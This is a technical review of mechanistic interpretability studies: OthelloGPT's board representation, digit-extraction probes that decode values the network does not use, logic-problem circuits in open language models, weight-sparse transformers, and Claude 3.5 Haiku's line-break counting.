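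Maar had less success with the neurons that flip discs. Many seemed to respond to particular lines of trapped discs, so Maar tested this by keeping only the neurons assigned to lines on the board and replacing the others with their averages. This reproduced the network's flips no better than replacing every neuron with its average, except in later layers, where many neurons were kept. Maar had checked the idea on only a couple of examples beforehand, and a bug in the code remains possible. Still, the failed test shows that a few convincing neurons are weak evidence about a whole layer.

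### One neuron's rule

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note behind the study by Lin and colleagues, traces one such neuron, neuron 421 in layer 1 (counting layers from 0), in detail.

Take the earlier example, in which Black plays A4, traps the white discs on B4 and C4, and already has D4. Afterwards, all three discs below A4 are black and White is about to move, so all three should have the label "theirs". Neuron 421 writes exactly that. Its rule is:

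- if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are both filled, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs"

D4 needs no check because the central squares are never empty. A neuron in layer 0 that detects moves to A4 helps activate neuron 421. Another neuron in layer 0 blocks it if B4 is still empty. If a player took B4 earlier, three attention heads carry a signal from that move that switches off the blocking neuron. The note doesn't trace how the network checks C4.

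This rule only approximates Othello's. A4 can be legal because of a line along row A or a diagonal, in which case B4 and C4 may keep their colours. In 7 of the 50 games examined, at least one of these discs belonged to the player about to move, but the neuron still activated and pushed the label in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the error by layer 4. In 6 other games, B4 or C4 was empty and the neuron stayed inactive, as the rule predicts.

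Even when the rule is right, it explains only part of how the model labels a square. In one game, neuron 421 supplied about 37 per cent of the change that gave C4 the label "theirs", and about 60 per cent of the neuron's activation came from the signal that a player had just taken A4. Multiplying the two gives 22 per cent, in line with the note's estimate that the rule explains 20 to 25 per cent of the change. Two other neurons with similar effects contributed much of the rest.

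Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network computes its board with "a bag of independent heuristics", although they can't rule out a single algorithm running alongside them. The A4 rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The labels of individual squares also change back and forth in the early layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up many rules that are each sometimes wrong.

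### From the board to the legal moves

Once the network has represented the board, it has to find the empty squares where a move would trap at least one of the opponent's discs. For example, C1 is legal if it is empty, D2 is "theirs" and E3 is "mine". Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns and looked for neurons that detect them.

In layers 4 to 6, they found neurons that each support a single move and together detect 75.2 per cent of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. The share was 90.6 per cent with a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to single-move neurons. The true coverage may be higher. Counting every possible line on the board gives exactly 1,036, but 76 of these begin on a central square, where nobody can play. Without them, the shares would be about 81 and 98 per cent.

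A neuron can detect a pattern without having much effect on the output. When Lin and colleagues ablated these neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the supported move fell by an average of only 1.5 per cent, while other moves barely changed. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the supported move by an average of 15 per cent, so the pattern neurons there suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons help even out the probabilities, since training on random games rewards giving legal moves equal probability.

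Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to every MLP neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the labels of the squares, the latest move and the discs it turned over. The branches that lead to high activations form a readable rule, such as the one for C1 above. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45 per cent).

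That share depends partly on the method. A tree can have at most four yes-or-no questions in a row, while a line with three trapped discs involves five squares, so some of the remaining neurons may follow exact rules that are too long for the trees. Others may respond to quantities that no short rule captures, or work only in groups.

Singh and colleagues then replaced well-described neurons with the predictions of their trees, several layers at a time. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas replacing the same neurons with their averages sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that the trees capture what those neurons contribute, but the test did not replace the attention heads, the last layer or any of the poorly described neurons.

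A more specific test used two lines for each square, one diagonal and one straight. Singh and colleagues set the neurons for one line to zero, then compared boards that contained only that line with boards that contained only the other. Results were weaker for the squares around the centre. For the 48 squares farther out, they were:

| Effect on the move | Boards with the targeted line | Boards with the control line |
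|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the line that their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that their analysis is missing other mechanisms. On some boards, a third line may also have made the move legal, in which case the network should have kept predicting it.

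### Does a readable board amount to a world model?

Part of the dispute over OthelloGPT comes from two meanings of "world model". Chawla and colleagues use the term for an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the state of the game. Under a stricter definition, the network would also have to treat the same board in the same way regardless of how the players reached it, and update it correctly after any legal move.

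*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test of the stricter version by Vafa and colleagues. They found that a network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal moves, most of the resulting games were invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can have a readable board and predict legal moves almost perfectly while probably relying on memorised sequences.

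This is a serious objection to treating a successful probe as proof of a coherent world model. It applies less directly to the network most of the studies above examined, because the version trained on random games didn't show these failures. Random play produces many unusual positions, which probably makes memorised sequences less useful.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) supports the broader definition. It compares seven language models trained on Othello, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports that they learned highly similar board features. These features are therefore unlikely to depend on one architecture. But their similarity doesn't establish that the models update the board correctly.

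Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the network trained on random games gave to illegal next moves over 1,000 games. This stayed low for most of the game but increased as the game went on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. The result is compatible with Maar's much smaller error rate, because a network can give 7 per cent of its probability to illegal moves and still rank a legal move first. Maar also found that the board in each layer becomes less accurate after a certain number of moves, which may explain some of the late errors.

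Cao and colleagues then gave the network games that contained illegal moves. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish moves to occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves made out of turn. A second detector, which needed no labelled examples of illegal moves, flagged a move if the residual stream then changed less than usual from one move to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

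Both detectors show that rule violations leave a trace in the activations. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests for later, so it is still unknown whether the network uses that trace. On balance, the network trained on random games represents the board, has been shown to use that representation, and follows the rules well but imperfectly. An approximate updating procedure that gets less reliable over a long game would produce this combination.

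### Why the move rule is harder to explain

Researchers can easily label the board by replaying a game, and the network happens to store those labels along linear directions, so a probe can find the board without any theory of how the network computed it. Game programs don't provide labels for the network's intermediate steps, such as "A4 has just been played and B4 is filled", so researchers have to guess these steps or search for them neuron by neuron.

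There are also many more rules than board directions. Representing the board takes 192 directions, while the final test for legal moves has to cover 960 possible lines, often with several neurons contributing to the same move. The model also needs rules for updating the board, and the best-traced one explains less than a quarter of one change on one square.

It is also unclear how short a complete explanation could be. One reader of Lin and colleagues' post argued that many local checks may still be an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would look much like this if it ran all its checks in parallel. The length of a complete explanation depends on whether a short description can generate the whole list of checks.

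The pattern neurons nearly meet that condition, since one sentence about trapped discs generates all 960 lines. A network with one reliable neuron per line would follow the rule exactly. Neuron 421 fits less well, because it sometimes pushes squares towards the wrong label and depends on other components to correct these errors. An explanation would have to include those corrections, and nobody has found a short description that generates them.

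It is also unclear how the pattern neurons affect the output. Maar removed from the last MLP's input everything that layers 1 to 6 had written, except what the last attention layer passed on. The share of illegal top choices rose only from 0.007 to 0.061 per cent, and the F1 score for the full set of legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961. The pattern neurons in layers 4 to 6 can therefore write directly to the logits, but the network barely depends on this route. The last attention layer can carry enough of the information, but none of these studies explains what its heads read or how the last MLP uses that information.

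## Digit extraction: intermediate results that are present but not passed on

Probes can read the board in OthelloGPT, and editing the network's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts, so the network uses what the probes find. By contrast, *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) studies an arithmetic network that doesn't pass the steps of the textbook method on to its answer, even though probes find every step in a sensible order.

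The task is to find one digit of a number written in another base. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit that multiplies B^D when N is written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" gives the remainder, as in modular addition. In base 16, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so its digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The textbook steps give the same result:

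| D | Power, 16^D | Quotient, 255 / 16^D | Rounded down | Remainder mod 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers, each with a 384-dimensional residual stream, on numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The prompt gives N, B and D digit by digit, each preceded by an identifying letter, and ends with an output marker. The network then writes the answer as two decimal digits. For the test, they held back all pairings of 100 chosen numbers with five chosen bases, so each network had seen every test number and every test base in training, but never the two together. Average accuracy was 99.83 per cent, and two of the three networks made no mistakes.

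### Every textbook step is readable

The probes here predict a quantity instead of a yes or no. Their score, R², is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, so a perfect probe scores 1. Darade and Thorat compared the probes with a linear formula that used only the raw values of N, B and D:

| Quantity | Where the probe did best (layers counted from 0) | R² of the probe | R² from raw N, B and D |
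|---|---|---|---|
| Power | D token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quotient | D token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Quotient, rounded down | D token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

This looks like the textbook algorithm spread over the layers. The D token is a natural place for the first three steps because D comes after N and B in the test prompts, so the causal mask allows its token to attend to both.

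The second baseline is more worrying. Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on untrained networks with random weights and could already decode the intermediate steps to a substantial degree. For the quotient at the D token, training never closed more than about 33 per cent of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one, so a trained score of 0.96 at layer 2 implies an untrained score of roughly 0.94. Training closed much more of the gap for the power (98 per cent at layer 0) and the answer (89 per cent at layer 9).

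Darade and Thorat attribute the early readability to the architecture, the way the prompt is split into tokens and the shape of the dataset. The numbers in the task make this plausible. R² penalises large errors most, and the quotient is large mainly when D is 0, where it equals N. In base 16, the quotient of a number below 1,000 can reach 999 at D = 0, but only about 62 at D = 1 and less than 4 at D = 2. A probe that returned N when D was 0 and a fixed small number otherwise would have an R² above 0.99 in that base without doing any division.

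The perfect score for the power is also easier to achieve than it seems. The probe data cover only ten bases, which allow at most 58 combinations of base and digit position. With 384 weights, a probe could come close to being a lookup table for them. Holding out whole bases when fitting the probe would be a harder test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects other cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis detected responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running every analysis on a random network as a control.

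### What the output reads from the D token

To test whether the network uses these quantities, Darade and Thorat first blocked the two output positions from attending to the D token at selected layers, leaving all other attention unchanged.

| Layers at which the outputs cannot read the D token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
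| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| all | 32.06% |

The outputs evidently get most of the information they use from the D token very early. With the route fully closed, accuracy falls to about a third, which is roughly what one would expect from a network that has N and B but no information about which of three or four digits to output.

The timing alone doesn't show what the outputs read, because layer 1 attention reads the D token's state after layer 0, when probes could already decode the quotient fairly well. Darade and Thorat therefore used patching to replace what the outputs read from the D token with the corresponding values from a second prompt, the donor.

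The first test used layer 1 only, with donors that had the same N and B but a different D. The network gave the donor's answer 67.6 per cent of the time and kept its own 25.1 per cent. Across the three networks, the share of answers following the donor ranged from 43 to 81 per cent, so other layers carry some of the same information.

The decisive experiment patched the route at every layer and used three kinds of donor, which differed from the original prompt only in N, only in B or only in D. The textbook account predicts a different result from an account in which the outputs read nothing but D. Suppose that the original prompt asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16, so the correct answer is 15:

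| Change in the donor | Donor's rounded quotient | Answer if the outputs use that quotient | Answer if they use only D |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100 | 6 | 06 | 15 |
| B = 10 | 25 | 09 | 15 |
| D = 2 | 0 | 00 | 00 |

(The 09 assumes that the outputs still take the base, 16, from the original prompt. If they took it from the donor, the answer would be 05, which also differs from 15.)

The results matched the last column. When the donor differed in N or B, the networks kept their original answer every time. When it differed in D, they never kept it, and 99.84 per cent of answers followed the donor. The results for donors with a different B are also evidence that the power B^D is not passed on, since it would have changed with B.

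This is unusually strong evidence about the D token. In these prompts it is the last token before the output marker, so anything stored there can affect the answer only through the route that Darade and Thorat patched. The quotient at the D token is therefore not passed on, however well a probe can read it. But they counted answers and did not measure logits, so they would have missed a contribution too weak to change any digit.

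The network may compute intermediate results it doesn't use because, as Darade and Thorat point out, a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If those weights combine N, B and D at the output, they may perform some of the same computation at the D token, which also has access to all three.

The training data may have encouraged this arrangement. Darade and Thorat trained the networks on all six orders of N, B and D, although the tests used only one. In four of the six, N or B comes after D, so the causal mask hides it from the D token. A network that relied on a quotient computed at D would need a second method for those prompts. The output positions can attend to all three inputs in any order. A network trained with D always last would not need a second method, and might well pass the quotient on.

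### Where the three numbers meet

The networks could still combine N, B and D at another token before the output. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention routes sufficient for the task. Starting from the output positions, they blocked each incoming route over more and more layers. They kept a route if blocking it lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points, then searched for routes into its starting point in the same way. With only these routes open, the networks used about 20 per cent of the candidate connections, counted layer by layer, and still got 93.4 per cent of answers right.

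In this reduced network, the digits of N, the digits of B and the digit D travel to the output mostly by separate routes. Another route connects the first output position to the second. The search found 18 routes across the three networks, and 17 of them appeared in all three. Darade and Thorat also repeated the search 27 times with stricter and looser thresholds. These searches found only one new route between fields before the output, which ran from the letter N to the letter B and appeared in three searches. The letter N is the first token in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents it from attending to N's digits, and the route can't carry N's value.

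The search shows that these routes are nearly sufficient, but other sets might also work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour. Agreement between three networks doesn't rule out other sets, because the same search rule may pick the same option each time. The reduced networks also get about one in 15 answers wrong, compared with one in 600 for the full networks.

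Nobody has explained the late combination itself. The outputs need almost nothing from the D token after layer 3, which leaves six layers for that computation. The model might even compute the power, quotient and remainder at the outputs in those layers. Darade and Thorat don't rule this out, and claim only that the D token doesn't supply these values.

### Deleting a direction is a weaker test

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar gap in two-layer networks that complete sequences of nested brackets. To close the correct bracket, a network has to find the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Probes could recover how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two of them were in the nested structure, but deleting the directions for these quantities had little effect on accuracy. Blocking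 attention to the matching open bracket, however, reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking attention to a randomly chosen position.

The result for attention is convincing. The result for the deleted directions is harder to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in more than one form. If it writes a fact along two directions and a probe uses only the first, deleting that direction disables the probe but leaves the second copy intact. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested for this by training a new probe after each deletion, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained language models fine-tuned on such tasks lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy. Deleting as many random directions lowered accuracy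 by less than 3 per cent, so the representations that had looked unused were essential to the models' performance.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in their own networks. Their interventions on queries and keys showed that the directions for depth and distance helped steer attention. The digit-extraction result doesn't have the same weakness, because the patch replaced everything the outputs read from the D token, including any second copy and anything stored in a nonlinear form.

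Information can also be present in a model before it affects the output. In the image networks studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a probe could read the number of objects from the middle layers of the summary token with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The final answer is produced from this token, but swapping it changed the answer only when the swap was made in the last layers, possibly because attention was still updating it until then.

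An account that infers steps from probes therefore needs to test what the next component receives. The donor should differ in something that matters to the supposed step but not to a simpler explanation, as N and B did here. A comparable test for the Sudoku network, where experimenters pushed the stream along a probe's direction, would replace a naked-single neuron's input with its input from a board that differs in one digit of one row. If the neuron depends on the presence facts, it should stop or start firing exactly when that digit changes the number of candidates from one to two or back.

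Some networks do seem to use the intermediate results that probes find. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* compares transformers with short programs for the same tasks. For several tasks, probes could decode the programs' intermediate results from the transformers, and interventions showed that the directions involved were crucial for accuracy.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, studied transformers that run the same block of layers several times. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the network has to name the node a given number of steps from a starting node. In most of the networks they examined, probes decoded the intermediate nodes one after another, about one per pass when there were enough passes. On an untrained network, these probes stayed within 0.008 of chance, unlike the digit extraction probes, which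 beat chance even without training the network.

Sesodia and colleagues then copied the state at the output from a donor prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. In two of three networks, a swap after the second pass made every answer follow the donor. In the remaining network, this did not happen until the sixth pass. The state at the output therefore controls the answer, but the swap also copies anything else stored there, such as the donor's starting node. A donor with a different cycle can test whether the network uses the current node. If it does, it should continue from the donor's node along the cycle in its own prompt, and only one of five networks did.

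## Logic problems and small text tasks inside language models

The digit-extraction networks learned a single task, so every head and neuron was available for it. A language model performs thousands of tasks with the same components, most of which have little to do with any one puzzle. Researchers first have to find the few that matter, called a circuit. They can then try to trace the circuit from input to output, but even a complete account of it leaves the rest of the model unexplained.

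### From the question to the rule to the fact

*A Implies B* (2024) traces the circuit behind short logic problems in three pretrained language models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B). A typical problem has two rules: if A or B is true, so is C, and if D is true, so is E. The prompt adds that A and D are true and B is false, then asks about C.

The 2-SAT transformer only had to give a yes-or-no answer, but these models write a short proof, which here should begin "A is true". The first letter is the hard part because, to write the A, a model has to find the rule that ends in C, look up the facts about A and B, and pick the fact that settles the question. On problems with "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83 per cent of the time and Mistral-7B about 70 per cent, and their incorrect proofs went wrong at the first letter.

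For the main experiment, the researchers made a second prompt that asks about E instead of C, so that the proof should begin with D. They patched activations from one run into the other, one head at a time, and measured how far the logits moved between the two letters. In Gemma-2-9B, the heads that mattered belong to four families:

- Rule-locating heads work at the variable in the question. The main one gives more than 85 per cent of its attention to the end of the relevant rule, here the C in "A or B implies C".
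- Rule-moving heads copy the result to the colon after which the model will write its answer.
- Fact-processing heads attend from the colon to the facts. The main one gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the sentence with the relevant fact, "A is true".
- Decision heads attend to the letter that should come next. The main one gives it about 80 per cent of its attention.

(These percentages leave out attention to the worked examples at the start of the prompt.)

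Patching a head's queries, keys and values separately showed that only the values mattered in the main rule-moving head. This head attends to the same position whatever the question is, but the information there changes. In the main heads of the other families, the queries mattered, so the positions they attend to depend on the question.

The researchers tested the keys of the rule-locating heads by swapping the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. If a head finds its rule by matching keys, giving it the keys from the swapped prompt should send it to the wrong rule. As expected, the keys with the strongest effects belonged to the rule-locating heads.

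The MLPs seemed to matter much less. Their patching scores were mostly below 0.1 on a scale where values near 1 indicate a strong effect. The exception was the first MLP, which earlier researchers had described as an extension of the token embedding.

The MLPs may still do some reasoning, because patching can't detect computation that is the same for both prompts. For example, an MLP that marked A as true while processing the facts would produce the same output in both runs.

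### What thirteen heads can do

The four families contain 13 heads in all. To test whether these are sufficient, the researchers let them run normally on the original prompt and fixed every other head to its activations from the prompt about E. They then compared the logit difference between the two possible first letters with that of the intact model:

| Heads that run normally | Logit difference, relative to the intact model |
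|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |

At −1.0, the model prefers the answer to the other question as strongly as it normally prefers the right one. The 13 heads restore 94 per cent of the normal preference, and leaving out any one family nearly eliminates or reverses it. This is strong evidence that these heads carry the question's influence on the answer. It doesn't show that they could solve the problem alone, because the test fixed only attention heads, leaving the MLPs free to respond, and the two prompts were identical up to the question.

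The heads also don't strictly follow the order of the steps. One rule-moving head is in layer 20, before three of the four rule-locating heads. In Gemma-2-27B, which the researchers could analyse only partly, several fact-processing heads bypass the decision heads and affect the output directly. That model also has heads that respond to the words "and" and "or".

The logical step remains the least explained. The main fact-processing head already attends mostly to "A is true", so something earlier in the model has ruled out "B is false". Swapping the truth values in the facts had its strongest effect on the fact-processing heads, which confirms that they depend on those values. But *A Implies B* mostly analyses attention patterns and doesn't identify the directions in the residual stream that encode "true" or "needed for this rule".

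The researchers also trained three-layer transformers on the same task. These models were almost always right, but their steps were harder to separate. A partial answer was linearly readable after the second layer, and the same parts of the network processed facts and wrote the proof. A small network trained for one puzzle isn't necessarily easier to explain than a large general one, which may have more capacity to handle the steps separately.

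### Training a network to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which circuits should be easier to find, rather than searching an ordinary language model for a circuit. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

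In a dense transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every dimension, or channel, of the residual stream. In a sparse transformer, each neuron has so few nonzero weights that it can use only a handful of channels, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels (single dimensions of a head's queries, keys or values), and reads from and writes to the residual stream. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is a connection.

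The pruning method gives every node a number that determines whether it stays. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce a combination of the circuit's loss on the task and the count of nodes it keeps. A keep-or-delete decision has no slope for training to follow, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. It sets each deleted node to its average value over the model's ordinary training text, which amounts to mean ablation of nearly the whole network at once.

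The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as nearly sufficient.

### Nine connections that close a string

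A Python string has to close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. Tokenization makes the task easier, because an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form a single token.

Two neurons in the first MLP turn the embeddings of the two opening tokens into two signals. One signal detects any opening mark, and the other gives its type:

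| Token | Detector | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket and double mark | positive | positive |
| Bracket and single mark | positive | negative |
| Other tokens | about zero | about zero |

A single head in a later layer then predicts the closing mark. Its key depends on the detector, and its value depends on the type. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the attention score at each earlier position depends only on the detector. Suppose the opening mark scores 8 and 20 other tokens score 0. The mark then gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 20) ≈ 99.3 per cent of the attention, and the head copies its type almost unchanged. A positive value raises the logit of the closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of the closing single mark.

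This account covers all three stages, including the routing, which the Sudoku study does not explain. The key comes from two known neurons that read the embedding. Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions of the nodes by patching activations.

However, the account covers only the examples in the task. The circuit as described has no mechanism for favouring the later of two opening marks, so code that contains both types of string would be a natural further test. The two neurons and the head's channels also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes respond to other things in ordinary code.

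### Predicting a failure from the circuit

A second circuit predicts whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. An early head gives every token about the same attention, so its output is the average number of opening brackets per token. A later head predicts two closing brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the context. A flat list has one opening bracket and a nested list has two. In a context of 20 tokens, their averages are 0.05 and 0.10, and a threshold between those values can separate them. But in a context of 40 tokens, the nested list has an average of 0.05, the same as the flat list in 20 tokens.

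Gao and colleagues used this to predict mistakes in the unpruned model. Making a nested list longer lowered the probability of the correct ending, in step with the average stored in the residual stream. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list twice. The same dilution may occur in the Sudoku heads as a region fills up.

These predictions are good evidence for the explanation, even though it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that remained after pruning. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, is only partly understood. Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

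### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Current chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the scattered zeros in sparse models prevent them from working that way.

In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the efficiency of dense ones.

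They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models share some representations, but they don't show that the dense model uses the same nine-connection circuit.

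### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary dense model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model can't see the page, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were and whether the next word will fit. In the paper's main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

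A linear probe could read the character count from the stream after an early layer with an R² of 0.985, but the model stores the count along a twisting curve rather than a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in these averages. Ten features from a learned dictionary each respond to a range of counts and together mark out the curve.

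A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct while their vectors stay about the same length. A separate dimension for each count would take up 150 dimensions. Along a single direction, neighbouring counts would either be too close to tell apart or need very long vectors at the high end.

Several heads build this curve together. In the first layer, each important head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. That pattern gives a rough estimate of how many tokens the line contains. The head's OV circuit in effect multiplies this estimate by an average token length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five such heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

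### How a head compares two counts

The model stores the line width on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. To detect the end of a line, a head compares the count at the current token with the width stored at an earlier break.

A circle shows how this can work. Put the count i at the angle wi and the width k at the angle wk, and let the head's QK circuit turn one of them by wε, where ε is a fixed number of characters. The attention score is then proportional to:

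cos(w(k − i − ε))

The score peaks when exactly ε characters remain, for any width. On a straight line, the score would be proportional to i × k and would not peak there.

The peak on a plain circle is broad. If a full turn covers 150 characters and ε is 8, the score is 1.00 with 8 characters left and still 0.60 with 30 left. The extra bends in the real curve sharpen the peak. Gurnee and colleagues found this alignment in the weights of "boundary heads", which attend to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

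One head cannot distinguish all the relevant distances, because a response that rises and falls takes the same value on both sides of its peak. One boundary head gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter.

The final step in predicting a line break is to compare the characters remaining on the line with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in nearly orthogonal directions, so a weighted sum can indicate which is larger. A flat boundary in this space separated places where the line breaks from places where it doesn't, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

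### Which steps had a causal test

The evidence is uneven across these steps:

| Step | Evidence from activations or weights | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the character count | Features, probes and the curve | Deleting its directions hurt mainly line-break predictions; replacing the count changed the decision to break |
| Build the count from tokens | Attention patterns, OV weights and head outputs | Indirect: extra characters that distracted the heads disrupted the prediction |
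| Compare count and width | QK weights of the boundary heads | Deleting or replacing the estimate of characters remaining had similar effects |
| Compare the remainder with the next word | Separating boundary | None on the boundary itself |

The replacements used only the prompt about aluminum, so they show that the count can control the decision, but not how reliably it does.

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads that normally attend to a line break also attend to "@@", a string that marks positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew attention away from the break and disrupted the prediction, even though the line lengths stayed the same. They also tested 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect on the prediction, and the size of the effect was correlated with how much the string drew the heads' attention away from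 the break.

It is still unknown how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. The explanation of the final comparison is also incomplete, because the next word may span several tokens, or several words of different lengths may be plausible.

Finding the right quantities was also difficult. The team first tried probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they were testing for mixtures of line width and position that the model doesn't represent cleanly. As with Othello discs and Sudoku cells, the probes needed better labels, which in this case came from the dictionary features.

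T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the study using publicly available models. On text with 150-character lines, Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9 per cent of line breaks correctly and GPT-2-XL predicted 19.7 per cent. The much smaller Pythia-410m reached 63.8 per cent, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The stronger models also represented the character count along smooth curves, but probes worked best in layers 3 to 18, later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiments reproduce the representation, but they include no interventions and don't test the boundary heads.

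### What fixed attention patterns leave out

The line-break study began with an attribution graph, a map of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. Researchers usually hold the attention weights fixed when they draw such a graph, as Elhage and colleagues did to separate the OV circuit from the QK circuit. This makes it easy to calculate how one feature influences another through a head.

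However, the graph takes as given which words each attention head attends to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, so the model evidently copied the name. It doesn't show why the head attended to that name instead of another word, which is what a reader would most want to know.

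Their remedy splits the attention score into pairs of features. Suppose the stream at the current token is a sum of features u_i with strengths a_i, and the stream at an earlier token is a sum of features v_j with strengths b_j. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score is:

(W_Q x_current) · (W_K x_earlier) = the sum over i and j of a_i b_j (W_Q u_i) · (W_K v_j)

Each term measures how much one pair of features contributes to the score. Real scores also include terms for biases and for whatever the dictionary does not reconstruct. A second calculation, called head loadings, measures how much each head contributes to a connection in the graph, so researchers know which scores to examine.

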